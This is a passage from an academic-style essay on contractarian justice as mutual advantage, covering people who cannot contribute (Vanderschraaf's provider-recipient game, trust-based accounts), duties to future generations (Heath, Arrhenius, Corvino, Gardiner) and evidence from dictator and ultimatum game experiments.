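Another approach is to accept that only contributors have claims but argue that more people contribute than we usually notice. Eriksson mentions Stephen Hawking, who made great contributions to physics despite a severe physical disability. Others could contribute if they had better rehabilitation or if employers changed the work. As with the office lift, though, self-interested bargainers would pay only for changes that earned back their cost, and some people would still produce less than they need.

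Obeying the law might also count as a contribution. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argues that citizens owe one another distributive justice because they sustain a state together, partly by paying taxes and obeying its laws. Someone who cannot work can still refrain from crime. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage"), replies that others will give her a share in return for her restraint only if she could otherwise do serious harm. A severe physical disability makes most violent crime difficult, and a severe cognitive disability makes sophisticated fraud difficult. People's shares would then depend on their capacity for extortion. The bargainers might instead leave her alone because she leaves them alone, but that would not provide her with food.

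Affection has similar problems. A disabled man may give his sister a great deal of love, and she may gladly support him in return, but her neighbours get none of it, so they have no reason to share the cost. Eriksson adds that the arrangement would damage the relationship. If he will starve once she stops feeling loved, he cannot risk being in a bad mood or asking for an hour alone, while she can treat him as she likes.

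Beaudry considers how caring for people with severe intellectual disabilities might benefit the whole community. This care creates jobs, encourages medical advances that others may need one day, and teaches people about their own vulnerability. These benefits are real, but each gives disabled people a place in the bargain only as long as nothing else would provide it equally well. Bargainers who merely want to create jobs could subsidise another industry instead, and anyone who thinks that care is a better use of the money already believes that the people receiving it matter.

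### Trust as a contribution

Silvers and Francis make what Beaudry considers the best case for counting people with severe intellectual disabilities as contributors. They describe the social contract as a way of building trust, rejecting the view that it is a bargaining session between people of similar strength. They take their account of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, who holds that trusting people means accepting their power over something you care about, confident that they will not use it to do harm. Baier's example is the handshake, in which each person places the hand that might hold a weapon in the other's grip.

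Cooperation needs trust because no contract can specify what everyone must do in every circumstance, and because policing agreements takes a lot of resources. Almost anyone can take part in trusting relationships, including small children and most people with severe cognitive disabilities, though Silvers and Francis exclude people in deep comas or persistent vegetative states. They think that even a feral dog that gradually comes to trust a human helps shape the terms of the relationship, because the human has to learn what behaviour will gain and keep its trust.

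On this view, disabled people contribute partly because they cannot reward or punish anyone. Suppose a shopkeeper always gives the right change to a customer who cannot count. A supplier who notices this learns that the shopkeeper is honest even when cheating would be safe, and may give him credit. The customer has returned nothing directly, but her trust has let the shopkeeper earn a reputation that makes further cooperation easier. Biologists call this kind of exchange indirect reciprocity, because third parties reward the people who help others.

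Sheltered workshops, which are separate workplaces for disabled people, illustrate how an agreement based on trust would differ from a bargain. They paid their workers, such as blind people who made brooms, much less than ordinary employers paid. A bargainer could defend the workshops by arguing that both sides gained, since the workers would otherwise have had no jobs. Silvers and Francis hold that people can trust an agreement only if it includes them and does not penalise them for being different. They cite Jacobus tenBroek, the founder of the National Federation of the Blind, who condemned the workshops for taking advantage of disabled people and making their exclusion from ordinary work seem acceptable.

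Silvers and Francis also think their approach avoids a weakness in Nussbaum's. A law that transfers resources from the most capable to the least capable may cause resentment, because the most capable gain nothing from it. In a society where treating the weak well builds trust, everyone benefits from that trust.

Eriksson doubts that the benefit would cover the cost. People without disabilities can trust others too, and disabled people vary just as much in how trusting they are. This is a strong reply to the claim that disabled people add to the total amount of trust, but it is weaker against the shopkeeper example, where the valuable information comes from how others treat someone who cannot retaliate. However, that information would be much less valuable if everyone had openly agreed that the rules did not protect such customers, for the same reason that robbing only the helpless need not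 frighten off other trading partners.

Beaudry objects that Silvers and Francis use "trust" in two senses. Strangers who do business together need to be able to predict one another's conduct. This kind of trust need not involve goodwill, just as I can be confident that a purse left on a busy station platform will disappear. A woman with a severe intellectual disability trusts her carer in a richer sense, since she relies on the carer to have her interests at heart. So the argument needs evidence that betraying her trust would also make commerce less predictable. Silvers and Francis could reply that a good society needs the richer kind of trust as well, but Beaudry suspects that their argument would then rest on concern for vulnerable people, and that the language of contracts would only obscure this.

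Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, proposes a related way to lower the entry requirements. He argues that giving people an inferior status because they cannot make agreements does not solve the problem. He thinks theorists should instead require abilities that more people have, and suggests the capacity to share goals. A child who helps her father bake a cake shares a goal with him, though she could not negotiate the terms. Cook thinks such relationships create duties between equals. However, his proposal belongs to contractualism, and a purely self-interested father could admit that he shared a goal with his daughter without seeing why he owed her anything.

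If Silvers and Francis are right about the facts, protection for the vulnerable is reasonably likely, because communities that provide it will cooperate better. That protection would still be contingent, since people might find easier ways to show that they are trustworthy.

### Vanderschraaf's provider-recipient game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to show that vulnerable people could share in the bargain without contributing. He argues that the vulnerability objection depends on what he calls the Contribution Requirement, an assumption that mutual-advantage theorists can drop. Under this requirement, only those who can and do contribute to the cooperative surplus have a claim to any of it.

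Vanderschraaf developed the argument in *Strategic Justice* (2019), which Eriksson describes in detail. He presents justice as a set of conventions, much like Hume's, that settle partly conflicting interests. Anyone who keeps the rules can expect restraint from others in return, but can expect to lose it if she breaks them. This does not settle what happens to a person who cannot pursue her interests at all, and so can neither keep the rules nor break them. Vanderschraaf answers that people must contribute only if they can.

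To show that self-interested people could live by this rule, he devised a game that continues for an indefinite number of rounds. Each round has the same structure:

1. Chance pairs the members of the community and decides who will be the provider and who the recipient. It also decides whether the recipient is active or inactive.
2. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer.
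3. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good, which leaves both with nothing.
4. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider's decision is final.

Economists call an encounter with an active recipient an ultimatum game and one with an inactive recipient a dictator game. Ordinary members change roles from round to round, as people are well in some years and ill in others. Hume's weaker creatures, if they could do nothing for themselves, would be the recipient in a dictator game every round.

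An inactive recipient cannot punish a greedy provider, so other people must do it. Someone is guilty if she has ever offered an innocent partner less than half, and innocent otherwise. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept whatever an innocent provider offers, but destroy the good if the provider is guilty, even when the offer is generous. A provider who keeps everything from an innocent inactive recipient therefore gains in that round but is punished in later ones.

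Under these definitions, a person who is inactive all her life counts as innocent, because she never makes an offer and so never makes a mean one. Every provider who meets her must therefore give her half.

Sharing is advantageous because the first portion of a good is usually worth more to a person than the second. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 to a person, and half is worth about 0.71 because it meets her most urgent needs. If people provide half the time and are inactive half the time, they average 0.5 a round when providers keep everything and 0.71 when providers share equally. As in Becker's argument, people give up something when they have plenty so that they have enough when they would otherwise have nothing.

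Vanderschraaf also tested the rule on someone with less to gain from it, whose recipients are always inactive when she is the provider. If everyone shares with everyone, she gets 0.71 in every round. If people share only with active recipients, she gets 1 whenever she provides and nothing whenever she is inactive.

| Share of rounds in which she is inactive | Her average if people share with everyone | Her average if they share only with active recipients |
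|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 29.29% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.60 |

With these payoffs, she gains from universal sharing if she is inactive in more than 29.29 per cent of the rounds, the threshold Vanderschraaf found. Many people would exceed this threshold. A woman of 20 who expects to work until 65 and die at 85 will be inactive for 20 of her remaining 65 years, or about 31 per cent. If she expects to work until 70, the figure falls to 23 per cent, and she would prefer the narrower rule in this extreme case. Most providers would also meet some active recipients, so they would lose less by sharing with the others.

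### Which rule the producers would choose

Eriksson accepts that the game shows something important, namely that self-interested people can gain by sharing equally even when some contribute more than others. But she objects that Vanderschraaf should have compared universal sharing with an alternative in which people share with everyone who is temporarily inactive and exclude only those who will never be active.

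Suppose nine producers make 90 loaves a week, after allowing for days lost to illness, and a tenth person can never work. If all ten share equally, everyone gets 9 loaves, but if the producers leave out the tenth person, each of them gets 10, even when ill. The threshold of 0.2929 has no bearing on this choice, because a producer who is often ill receives a full share under either rule.

Punishment can sustain either a rule that includes the tenth person or one that excludes him, so it does not settle the choice between them. If the producers have agreed to include him, a producer who keeps his 9 loaves forfeits her own share in the following weeks, much as an earner in Sugden's model loses his good standing. If they have agreed to exclude him, a producer who gives him nothing keeps her good standing, and one who gives him a loaf has one loaf fewer. In either case, no one can gain by departing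 from the rule alone.

According to the folk theorem in game theory, the threat of punishment can hold people to a very wide range of rules when they expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future. The theorem can explain why a community keeps its rule, but not why it adopted that rule. The nine producers would all gain by agreeing to leave the tenth person out, just as the nine earners could each have saved 50p a week. To exclude him, the producers need only change the definition of innocence so that it no longer covers him.

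Vanderschraaf narrows the range of rules by accepting only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate when the surplus grew or shrank. Equal division among ten people meets this condition, because they can divide 100 loaves in the same way as 90. But equal division among only nine of them seems to meet it for the same reason, and Eriksson notes that the condition also leaves open possibilities other than equal sharing.

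In her 2024 article, Eriksson considers two reasons why self-interested people might still include everyone: they might be unable to tell who will never contribute, or excluding such people might cost too much. In the example, exclusion saves the producers a total of 9 loaves a week, so they gain from it whenever identifying and excluding the tenth person costs less than 9 loaves a week. Eriksson thinks it often would, because many severe disabilities are obvious. Governments also run many programmes specifically for disabled people, and cancelling a programme is administratively simple.

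Her argument is convincing for the clearest cases. Near the boundary, a producer with a worsening illness might vote for a generous rule because she fears that an official will exclude her. The producers could address that fear by excluding only people whose disabilities clearly prevent them from contributing, who are often the people with the greatest needs.

Vanderschraaf favours a system that includes everyone except those who refuse to do their part. Eriksson illustrates its appeal with an example of five friends who grow tomatoes together. Someone who took no part may ask for some tomatoes, but it seems odd for him to demand them as a matter of justice. This seems clearest if he chose not to help, less clear if he wanted to help but could not, and least clear if he has no other way to survive.

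Distinguishing people who will not work from people who cannot is morally attractive, but the growers lose the same number of tomatoes to each. They have a self-interested reason to punish the idler, who might respond by working, but none to feed someone who cannot work. Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf has added a moral premise. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for putting natural rights into the starting point of the bargain, and she thinks the same criticism applies to Vanderschraaf himself.

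### What Vanderschraaf can reply

Vanderschraaf can reply that he claimed only that rational, self-interested people can agree to share equally, not that they will. By Eriksson's account, he says this explicitly. Universal sharing also counts as mutually advantageous if that requires only that everyone do better than they would with no rules.

In the 2011 article he even argued that the real danger for his theory is that it may include too much, since a society that drops the Contribution Requirement might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He later suggested that communities would probably limit membership to human beings because that boundary is salient. But the ability to work is often salient too, and people might draw the line there instead.

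Vanderschraaf's theory also does not require people to be egoists. Van Schoelandt quotes him as saying that he does "not presuppose that the members of society have only egoistic preferences". Producers who care about their disabled neighbour could prefer 9 loaves and his company to 10 loaves without him. This answers Eriksson's question about why they would choose the generous rule, but Vanderschraaf had recommended justice as mutual advantage partly because it makes weak assumptions about what motivates people. If the result depends on sympathy, he has less to offer a reader who asks why an unsympathetic person should share. He has also considered how Hume's laws of humanity might fit into his account of justice, which would bring his position closer to Sugden's.

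Eriksson reports that he has since described his project as mainly explanatory. She finds this promising, because it might explain why most of us believe we should help people who cannot help us in return. Among our distant ancestors, keeping track of who would recover may have been a greater burden than sharing with everybody. Such a history could explain our belief without giving anyone today a reason to act on it. A modern state with good medical records could identify people who will not recover, and the history would not stop it from excluding them.

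The philosopher Jeppe von Platz objects that the game addresses the wrong problem. In "The silver bullet" (2022; abstract on his PhilPeople page), he agrees that the game shows that justice as mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations. But he understands the vulnerability objection to be that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. Finding more situations in which those who share benefit would therefore not be enough, since there could always be others in which they do not.

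Van Schoelandt agrees that mutual-advantage theorists cannot give such guarantees, and concludes that they must argue that critics ask too much of a theory of justice. This defence is reasonable if the critics want a guarantee that disabled people will in fact receive food and care. No theory can provide that, since people may ignore Barry's principles as easily as Vanderschraaf's. But von Platz wants a guarantee about what people owe one another, and an impartial theory can guarantee that the tenth person has a claim even when all nine producers disregard it. On Vanderschraaf's account, he has a claim only where the community's conventions give him one.

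Even if a community always fed the non-contributor, it might not owe him the food. Van Schoelandt notes that some critics would object if vulnerable people received the benefits of justice only by accident, or only because others had promised one another to provide them. If the nine producers fed him only because of such a promise, they could release one another from it, and he would have no grounds for complaint.

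The charge that protection is improbable remains open, and Van Schoelandt thinks it is the most useful one to study. How probable protection is depends on facts that differ between societies, such as how many people cannot contribute, how likely the rest are to lose the ability, and how much the rest produce. Van Schoelandt observes that in a modern economy many people may be capable of producing only a small surplus while others produce a vast one. A person may therefore become a net cost to her partners without any change in her health, if the market value of her work falls below the cost of her share.

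## Whether the bargain can cover future generations

Future people are the hardest case for justice as mutual advantage because, as Barry pointed out, their weakness is permanent. Someone born in 2150 can neither reward nor punish a person who died in 2100.

Becker's argument from insurance can also be made about power. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan held that if the strong cannot renegotiate a constitution later, they have a reason to give the weak some rights, because they may become weak themselves. Weikard (1997), in *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice*, points out that this reason does not extend to distant generations, since a selfish person can safely ignore the chance of living past 120.

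Gauthier's proviso does not by itself protect future generations, as his example of the polluted river shows. Weikard compares time to the river, because our production and consumption affect later people but theirs cannot affect us. If we have no dealings with people two centuries from now, the proviso permits us to leave them whatever damage is most convenient for us.

### A chain of overlapping lives

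Gauthier thought this conclusion was hasty. He wrote that generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with people older and younger than herself. When she agrees terms with her elders, she has to consider the terms she will later need from her juniors, who will have to consider their own juniors. Cooperation between people whose lives overlap therefore links people who will never meet.

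Arrhenius, in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999), uses a family to illustrate how future people can in a sense punish us, even if we and they are never alive at the same time. You will need care in old age, and your daughter could provide it. She will later need care from your nephew, who will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless you set that sum aside for him, your daughter will save her time and money for her own old age instead of spending them on you. If buying care would cost you more than £10,000, you lose by leaving your nephew nothing.

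The £10,000 is the price of his work. You have no reason to leave him more than £6,000 if he would do it for that, or more than £8,000 if you could buy care for that amount. A second nephew who is too ill to look after anyone gets nothing in any of these cases.

The chain also needs people to raise the next carers. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, reports an exchange on this point between Gauthier and the philosopher Annette Baier. Gauthier admitted that nursing infants are parasites in market terms, and hoped people would choose ties of affection that ground the contract between generations "in emotion as well as in reason". This hope is reasonable, but his theory was meant to work for people without such ties.

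### Heath's repeated game

Sauvé argued that Gauthier's theory gives people no reason to use resources at a sustainable rate. Gauthier escapes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma by having each person cooperate only if the others do. Sauvé thought this fails across time, because if each generation saves for the next only when earlier ones have saved, none will start.

Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) that the problem is a repeated game with overlapping players. Arrhenius gives a simpler version of Heath's model, in which people farm a cornfield together. Everyone lives for four periods of twenty years. In each period four people are alive, one from each age group, and at the end of the period the oldest dies and a newcomer takes her place.

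A person who cooperates gets 2 points for every cooperator, including herself. A person who defects gets 3 points plus 2 for every cooperator. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3.

| | All three others cooperate | Two others | One other | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| She defects | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Defecting always gains a person 1 point in the current period, so people who looked no further ahead would all defect and get 3. But they can do better by following what Heath calls a trigger strategy. Each person cooperates until her last period, then defects because nobody can punish her afterwards, and the others tolerate this. If anyone defects before his last period, everyone defects from then on.

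A person who follows this strategy gets 6 points in each of her first three periods, because three of the four people are cooperating. In her last period she defects and gets 9, for a total of 27. If she instead defects in her first period, she gets 7, because only two people are cooperating. Cooperation then collapses, and she gets 3 in each remaining period, for a total of 16.

This game answers Sauvé's puzzle about how saving could begin, because nobody in it has to wait for an earlier generation to go first. Heath also used the game to argue that people will not ruin the field for their successors. Suppose those alive in the first period can spread a fertiliser that raises that period's payoff from 2 points per cooperator to 3. Harvests then return to normal, but the soil is dead from the fifth period onwards.

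Nobody will cooperate in the fifth period, since there is nothing to gain. People in the fourth period can foresee that the others will defect later whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to the third period, then the second, then the first. Cooperation never starts, and everyone gets 3. The people in the first period would therefore do better to commit to leaving the fertiliser alone.

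Heath concluded that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones, because it can refuse to cooperate. In a note, he added that his argument avoids a problem raised by the philosopher Derek Parfit: a wasteful policy also changes who will exist, so it may leave no particular person worse off. Heath's farmers protect the soil for their own benefit, so they do not need to identify a victim.

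Arrhenius doubts that such a disputed form of reasoning can support a theory of justice. It requires people to be extremely rational and to be sure that everyone else is too. It can also mislead, as when a professor tells students that they will have an examination next week, on a day they will have no good reason to expect. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by then they would expect it. With Friday excluded, it cannot be on Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no examination, and are surprised when it comes.

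### Ruining the field for twenty years

In his main objection, Arrhenius grants Heath this reasoning but changes the damage in the example. The fertiliser again raises the payoff to 3 points per cooperator in the first period, but now it ruins the soil only in the fifth period, after which the field recovers.

In the fourth period the oldest person defects as usual. The second oldest defects too, because the soil will be useless for the rest of his life. The two youngest cooperate and get 4 points each. All four people alive in the fifth period get 3, and from the sixth period things are as before.

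The youngest person in the fourth period has been badly treated, but defecting would make her worse off. If she cooperates, she gets 4, 3, 6 and 9 over her life, a total of 22. If she defects, she gets 5 in that period and 3 in each of the next three, a total of 14. The person one step older also gets 22 by cooperating, and at most 17 by defecting in the fourth period. Both will therefore cooperate, so the people in the first period can count on their cooperation.

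The table works out the effect on everyone. For people already alive, it counts only the points they get from the first period onwards.

| | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest person in period 1 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| Second oldest | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Third oldest | 21 | 24 | +3 |
| Youngest | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| Person born in period 2 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| Person born in period 3 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
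| Person born in period 4 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| Person born in period 5 | 27 | 24 | −3 |

Everyone alive when the decision is made gains, and the next four people born lose. The losses total 18 points and the gains 10. People in the sixth period can spread the fertiliser again, and Arrhenius notes that this could continue forever.

Heath's threat works only if the damage outlasts everyone who is alive when it begins to approach. The youngest person in the fourth period has a reason to keep cooperating as long as she will live to see the field recover. In the four-period model, she will live to see it if the ruin lasts two periods, or forty years. Heath's own model has eight generations alive at once and allows six periods of ruin, which is sixty years if an eighty-year life is divided into eight. Arrhenius objects that the length of permissible damage should not depend on how a theorist divides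 up a lifetime, and that Heath gives no principled way to divide it.

### Leaving almost nothing

Permanent damage can also leave cooperation intact. Suppose the fertiliser weakens the soil for good, so that from the fifth period onwards people get 3.01 if they cooperate and 3 if they don't. Later generations have lost nearly everything they could have gained from the field, but they would still be slightly worse off if cooperation ended, so they have no reason to carry out the threat. Arrhenius's point is that this holds however small the surplus from cooperation is, as long as it is more than zero.

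Earlier people can also reduce what later people would have without cooperation, for example by emptying the rivers of fish and the forests of game. In Gauthier's bargain between two farmers, by contrast, what each could produce alone was fixed. Suppose the fertiliser reduces the payoff without cooperation from 3 to 0, and the payoff from cooperating to 1. Later generations are then much poorer and must cooperate to survive. Their threat to refuse is weaker because it would be very odd for them to carry it out.

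Neither policy counts as depletion under Heath's definition, which covers only policies that would foreseeably leave people able to gain less together than they would have without cooperation. Heath accepted that his argument from the threat does not rule out every bad outcome. He proposed choosing among the stable outcomes by imagining a bargain between all generations, which would divide the surplus roughly equally. He also appealed to narrow compliance, Gauthier's policy of refusing unfair terms.

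A fixed habit of refusing unfair terms would protect the people in the fertiliser case. The youngest of those who spread it is still alive in the fourth period, and she would suffer if the two young people refused to work. But the fertiliser is already in the soil by the time those two are born, so refusing cannot undo the harm. If both refuse, the younger gets 3 in every period, a total of 12 instead of 22, so someone who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to acquire this habit.

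Heath acknowledged that game theory does not determine which terms later generations should find acceptable, so a theorist is free, he wrote, "to make something up". Arrhenius replies that this gives up the link between morality and rational self-interest, which was the reason for adopting the theory. If the imagined bargain determines what is fair, the threats have no effect on it.

### What the living gain from expecting successors

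In Heath's account, later generations protect themselves by threatening to stop cooperating. Corvino (2022) argues in *Why we need future generations* that unborn people also benefit the living directly, because the living can expect them to exist. Companies pay for research whose results they hope to sell to customers decades from now, and governments borrow against the taxes of people not yet born. The Channel Tunnel, built between 1988 and 1994 for £9.5 billion, was 80 per cent funded by debt. Its owner had the right to run it for 55 years, later extended to 99, and first paid a dividend in 2009. Lenders financed the builders' wages partly because they expected later travellers to pay fares.

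Corvino extends this to people who will never overlap with us by supposing astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, middle-aged people would find it very hard to get long-term credit, so they would have little reason to honour debts they had inherited. Someone deciding in 2040 whether to buy a long-term bond would foresee this and spend the money instead. The economy would suffer long before the disaster, and so would people who expected to die before it.

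Corvino infers that self-interested people would leave their successors well enough off to continue the projects the living have begun. He calls this level transgenerational sufficiency. On his account, providing it is a duty of justice only while the living give up no more than they gain by doing so.

Corvino tests the argument on the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C of global warming. He cites an estimate that average output per head in 2100 would be 5 per cent lower at 2°C. He admits that such a loss might end only some of our projects, but argues that nobody can know which ones, so the uncertainty would threaten every long-term investment.

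This seems too strong. Investors already put money into companies without knowing which will survive, and a world 5 per cent poorer than it might have been would still have plenty of customers. Corvino has good evidence that the living would suffer if they expected no successors, but much less reason to think they would suffer noticeably from leaving their successors somewhat worse off, which is what most disputes about climate and debt concern.

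The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a less commercial reason for needing successors. He imagines that a virus makes everyone infertile, and argues that people would then see little point in cancer research, writing books or even playing games. Corvino agrees that these activities would lose much of their value, but he thinks money matters more. If only one cancer researcher knew about the virus, she might carry on, since she would keep her salary, her colleagues and her interest in the problems. Once everyone knew, her funders would withdraw and she would have to stop.

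On both accounts, the benefit comes from what the living believe about the future. If they bury poison that will leak in 300 years and nobody finds out, investors remain confident and novelists still imagine future readers. The living gain as much as if they had disposed of the poison safely, and they save the expense.

### Gardiner's time bomb

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, thinks that attempts to link generations by a chain have so far failed. In *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009), he argues that the problem between generations is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Gosseries and Meyer explain two of his reasons in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*. First, several factories that pollute a lake they all use can all gain by agreeing to stop, but the first generation to cut a long-lasting pollutant makes a sacrifice and gets nothing back from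 its successors. Second, the factories can overcome the obstacles to agreement, for example by signing an enforceable contract, but nothing could enable people who never coexist to reach an agreement.

Gardiner tests chains with the example of a time bomb that a generation sets to explode after everyone it overlaps with has died. Each generation can treat its immediate successors well and still pass the bomb on. A defender of the chain can reply that the last generation before the explosion will struggle to get cooperation from the young people who face it. That generation would therefore demand compensation from its own elders, who would demand it from theirs, until the demands reached the generation that set the bomb. This reply repeats Heath's argument and has the same limits. It works only if everyone in between knows about the bomb and the young do better by refusing to cooperate than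 by making the best of what they have left.

Gardiner considers two other ways to extend a contract among people alive at the same time to cover future generations. One is to assume that they care about their descendants, as Rawls did in discussing savings. The other is to keep them from knowing which generation they belong to. Either might produce better terms for later generations, but a self-interested person who knows her place in time could reject both. Gardiner concludes that if these approaches fail too, contract theorists will have to consider a contract between all generations.

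Other philosophers base obligations to future generations on what each generation has received, rather than on a threat. Axel Gosseries calls one such view descending reciprocity: each generation owes the next at least as much as it received from the one before. Barry had asked why receiving something should oblige anyone to give something back. Gosseries answers that people who destroy what their predecessors made are free-riding on their predecessors' efforts. Corvino objects that much of what we inherit was never meant as a gift. The people who built the first railways, for example, wanted to use them. He also notes that, on this view, a generation that inherits a ruined climate would owe its successors nothing better.

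A related argument bases duties to future generations on duties that contemporaries owe one another. We have duties to children alive today, including a duty to leave them able to fulfil similar duties to their own children. Meijers (2024), in *Zipper arguments and duties regarding future generations*, finds some versions of the argument surprisingly resilient in real conditions, but says that all of them have serious theoretical drawbacks. People can only have a duty to pass on what they are able to, so a generation that leaves its children little also reduces what those children owe to their own. If one generation fails to comply, the chain of duties may break for everyone after it.

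### How much the young can demand

The argument from overlap is strongest where old people depend on the work of the young. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, uses retirement to show that this dependence is greater than it looks. Even pensioners who think they support themselves with private savings need younger people to grow their food and provide their care. Younger people could also refuse to honour those savings, for example by letting inflation make them worthless.

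Retirement also shows how the young can influence decisions made decades earlier. In his 1997 article, Heath described older Canadians who wanted to leave the national pension plan. Their generation had paid so little into it that many expected younger workers to refuse to make up the difference, and this expectation gave the older Canadians a reason to leave first.

But the young have this influence only while there are enough of them. Suppose 60 workers pay 20 units each to support 100 pensioners, who get 12 each. If only 30 workers follow and pay at the same rate, the original 60 will get 10 each when they retire. They may do better to end the scheme and save for themselves. Corvino thinks this could happen in countries whose populations keep shrinking. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár 2024) also examines how such cooperation can break down as populations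 change.

Even where the young have real power, gaining more does not always increase their inheritance. Weikard considers an older generation that takes control of a resource and must later share what is left with newcomers who never agreed to the original division. The more the older generation expects the newcomers to take, the more it uses before they arrive.

The next table applies his reasoning to 90 barrels of oil. The figures are calculated on the assumption that satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the amount used, so half the oil gives about 71 per cent of the satisfaction that all of it would.

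| Share of the remainder the young can take | Old use at once | Remainder | Young get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| One third | 54 | 36 | 12 |
| One half | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Four fifths | 75 | 15 | 12 |

Young people who can take four fifths of what remains end up with no more than those who can take one third, because they have much less to divide. Heath denied that generations would renegotiate the division, since the cooperative rule settles what is rational for every generation. In Weikard's account, though, newcomers never agreed to the old division, and they do better by renegotiating it whenever they are strong enough.

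Overlap therefore protects only people whose future work matters to someone now alive, directly or through the people in between. Self-interest requires the living to leave them enough to stay able and willing to cooperate, which may be far less than the undiminished opportunities that Barry thought we owed them. It does not protect them from harm that leaves cooperation just worth continuing, although people may show more restraint than self-interest requires. A woman born in 2150 with a severe disability gets nothing from the chain, because nobody before her will ever need her work. The nephew's claim to the £10,000 also depends on your daughter's need for him, and would lapse if she could get the same care more cheaply from a machine.

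## Whether people restrain themselves toward those who cannot retaliate

Self-interest gives no one a reason to provide for a woman who will be born in 2150 with a severe disability. If people do provide for her, they must have some other motive. Contractarians and Barry disagree about whether a theory of justice can rely on such a motive.

Contractarians say that people will not act on an impartial reason unless they have an interest in doing so. A landlord who can safely evict a sick tenant may admit that nobody in the tenant's position could accept the rule she is following, and still evict him. Barry answered that people want more than their own advantage. According to Cross, Barry's argument assumes that they also want to live under rules that everyone accepts freely.

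### The agreement motive

Barry called this desire the agreement motive. It differs from generosity because someone who has it may keep a large share if she thinks the others have no reasonable objection. But she will not keep it merely because they are too weak to stop her. Barry thought fair politics also depended on this motive. According to Cross, he wanted people to give way to a reasonable objection, whoever raised it. For example, ministers might drop a cut to disability benefits because a claimant has shown that it is unfair, even though claimants are too few to affect the next election.

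*The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* accepts that Barry was right to care about motives but doubts that the desire for agreement is already widespread. Barry allowed that people have many other moral motives, such as religious duty, and the review questions why the desire for agreement should always outweigh them. It also quotes Will Kymlicka, who asked what it could mean to desire agreement with infants, or to justify our actions to people who do not exist yet. A spokesman can state an infant's objection, but this won't restrain adults unless they already care about answering it.

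Theories of mutual advantage have a similar difficulty. Vanderschraaf holds that people follow the conventions of justice because each sees that doing so is in her interest. In *Justice & its motives*, Weithman (2021) argues that the theory depends on principles prior to those conventions and does not explain why people would take an interest in those principles.

What is just and what will make the strong comply are separate questions. A shopkeeper may pay a gang every month, but his compliance does not make the payments just. If a farmer stops paying his workers once he learns that no inspector will come, he still owes them their wages.

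Barry wanted a theory to answer both questions, but he kept them separate. Gauthier tied them more closely because he did not want morality to depend on sympathy, though he never denied that people feel it. Evidence of kindness therefore does not refute Gauthier, but it is relevant to whether people can do what Barry asked of them.

### Dividing money with someone who has no say

The simplest experiment is the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to split money with a stranger who has no say. The two usually interact only once and never learn each other's names, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing.

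The legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half, and 5 per cent gave everything.

The ultimatum game adds a veto that lets the recipient leave both players with nothing. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993) reports that in earlier ultimatum experiments the most common proposal was an equal split, and fewer than one proposal in a hundred came close to taking everything. In dictator games the most common choice is to give nothing. So some people share without fear of reprisal, but many more share equally when the recipient can punish them.

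The power to refuse an offer protects people less when they cannot afford to refuse. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues offered people in Indian villages shares of sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The more money was at stake, the less often recipients rejected a given percentage, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost nothing. A poor worker who would lose months of income by refusing a bad offer is in much the same position as someone who has no power to refuse.

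In most dictator games the dictator can give but cannot take. In 2007 the economist John List ran a version that allowed both. When dictators could only give, about seven in ten gave something. When they could also take up to $5 of the other player's money, only about one in ten gave anything, and most took some. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of adding an option to take. But Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his study in 2014 and found that the option did have a significant effect, though Engel's other results held up, according to FORRT's replication entry *Dictator games*.

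One explanation is that people want to avoid the meanest choice available. Keeping everything looks mean when the only alternative is to give, but moderate when the player could also have taken from the other. If so, the 28 per cent average partly reflects the limited choices in the usual game. List's version is closer to the position of people who cannot resist, because the strong can take what the weak have as well as refuse to help them.

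List also tried a version in which both players had earned their money by working. Most dictators then neither gave nor took. This suggests that many people respect property its owner cannot defend, at least if she has worked for it, but it is less reassuring for someone who has never been able to work.

### Three players and one veto

In an experiment with 216 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, Güth and van Damme grouped a powerless person with one who had some power. Player X proposed how to divide 120 points, worth money, among X, Y and Z. Y could accept or reject the proposal, and if Y rejected it, all three got nothing. Z had no decision to make.

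The researchers varied what Y knew. When Y saw the whole proposal, experienced proposers gave Y about 40 points and Z about 10. When Y saw only her own share, she still got about a third of the points, but Z's share fell almost to 5, the lowest the rules allowed. When Y saw only Z's share, she still had her veto but could not tell when to use it, and X gave her very little, on average less than Z got.

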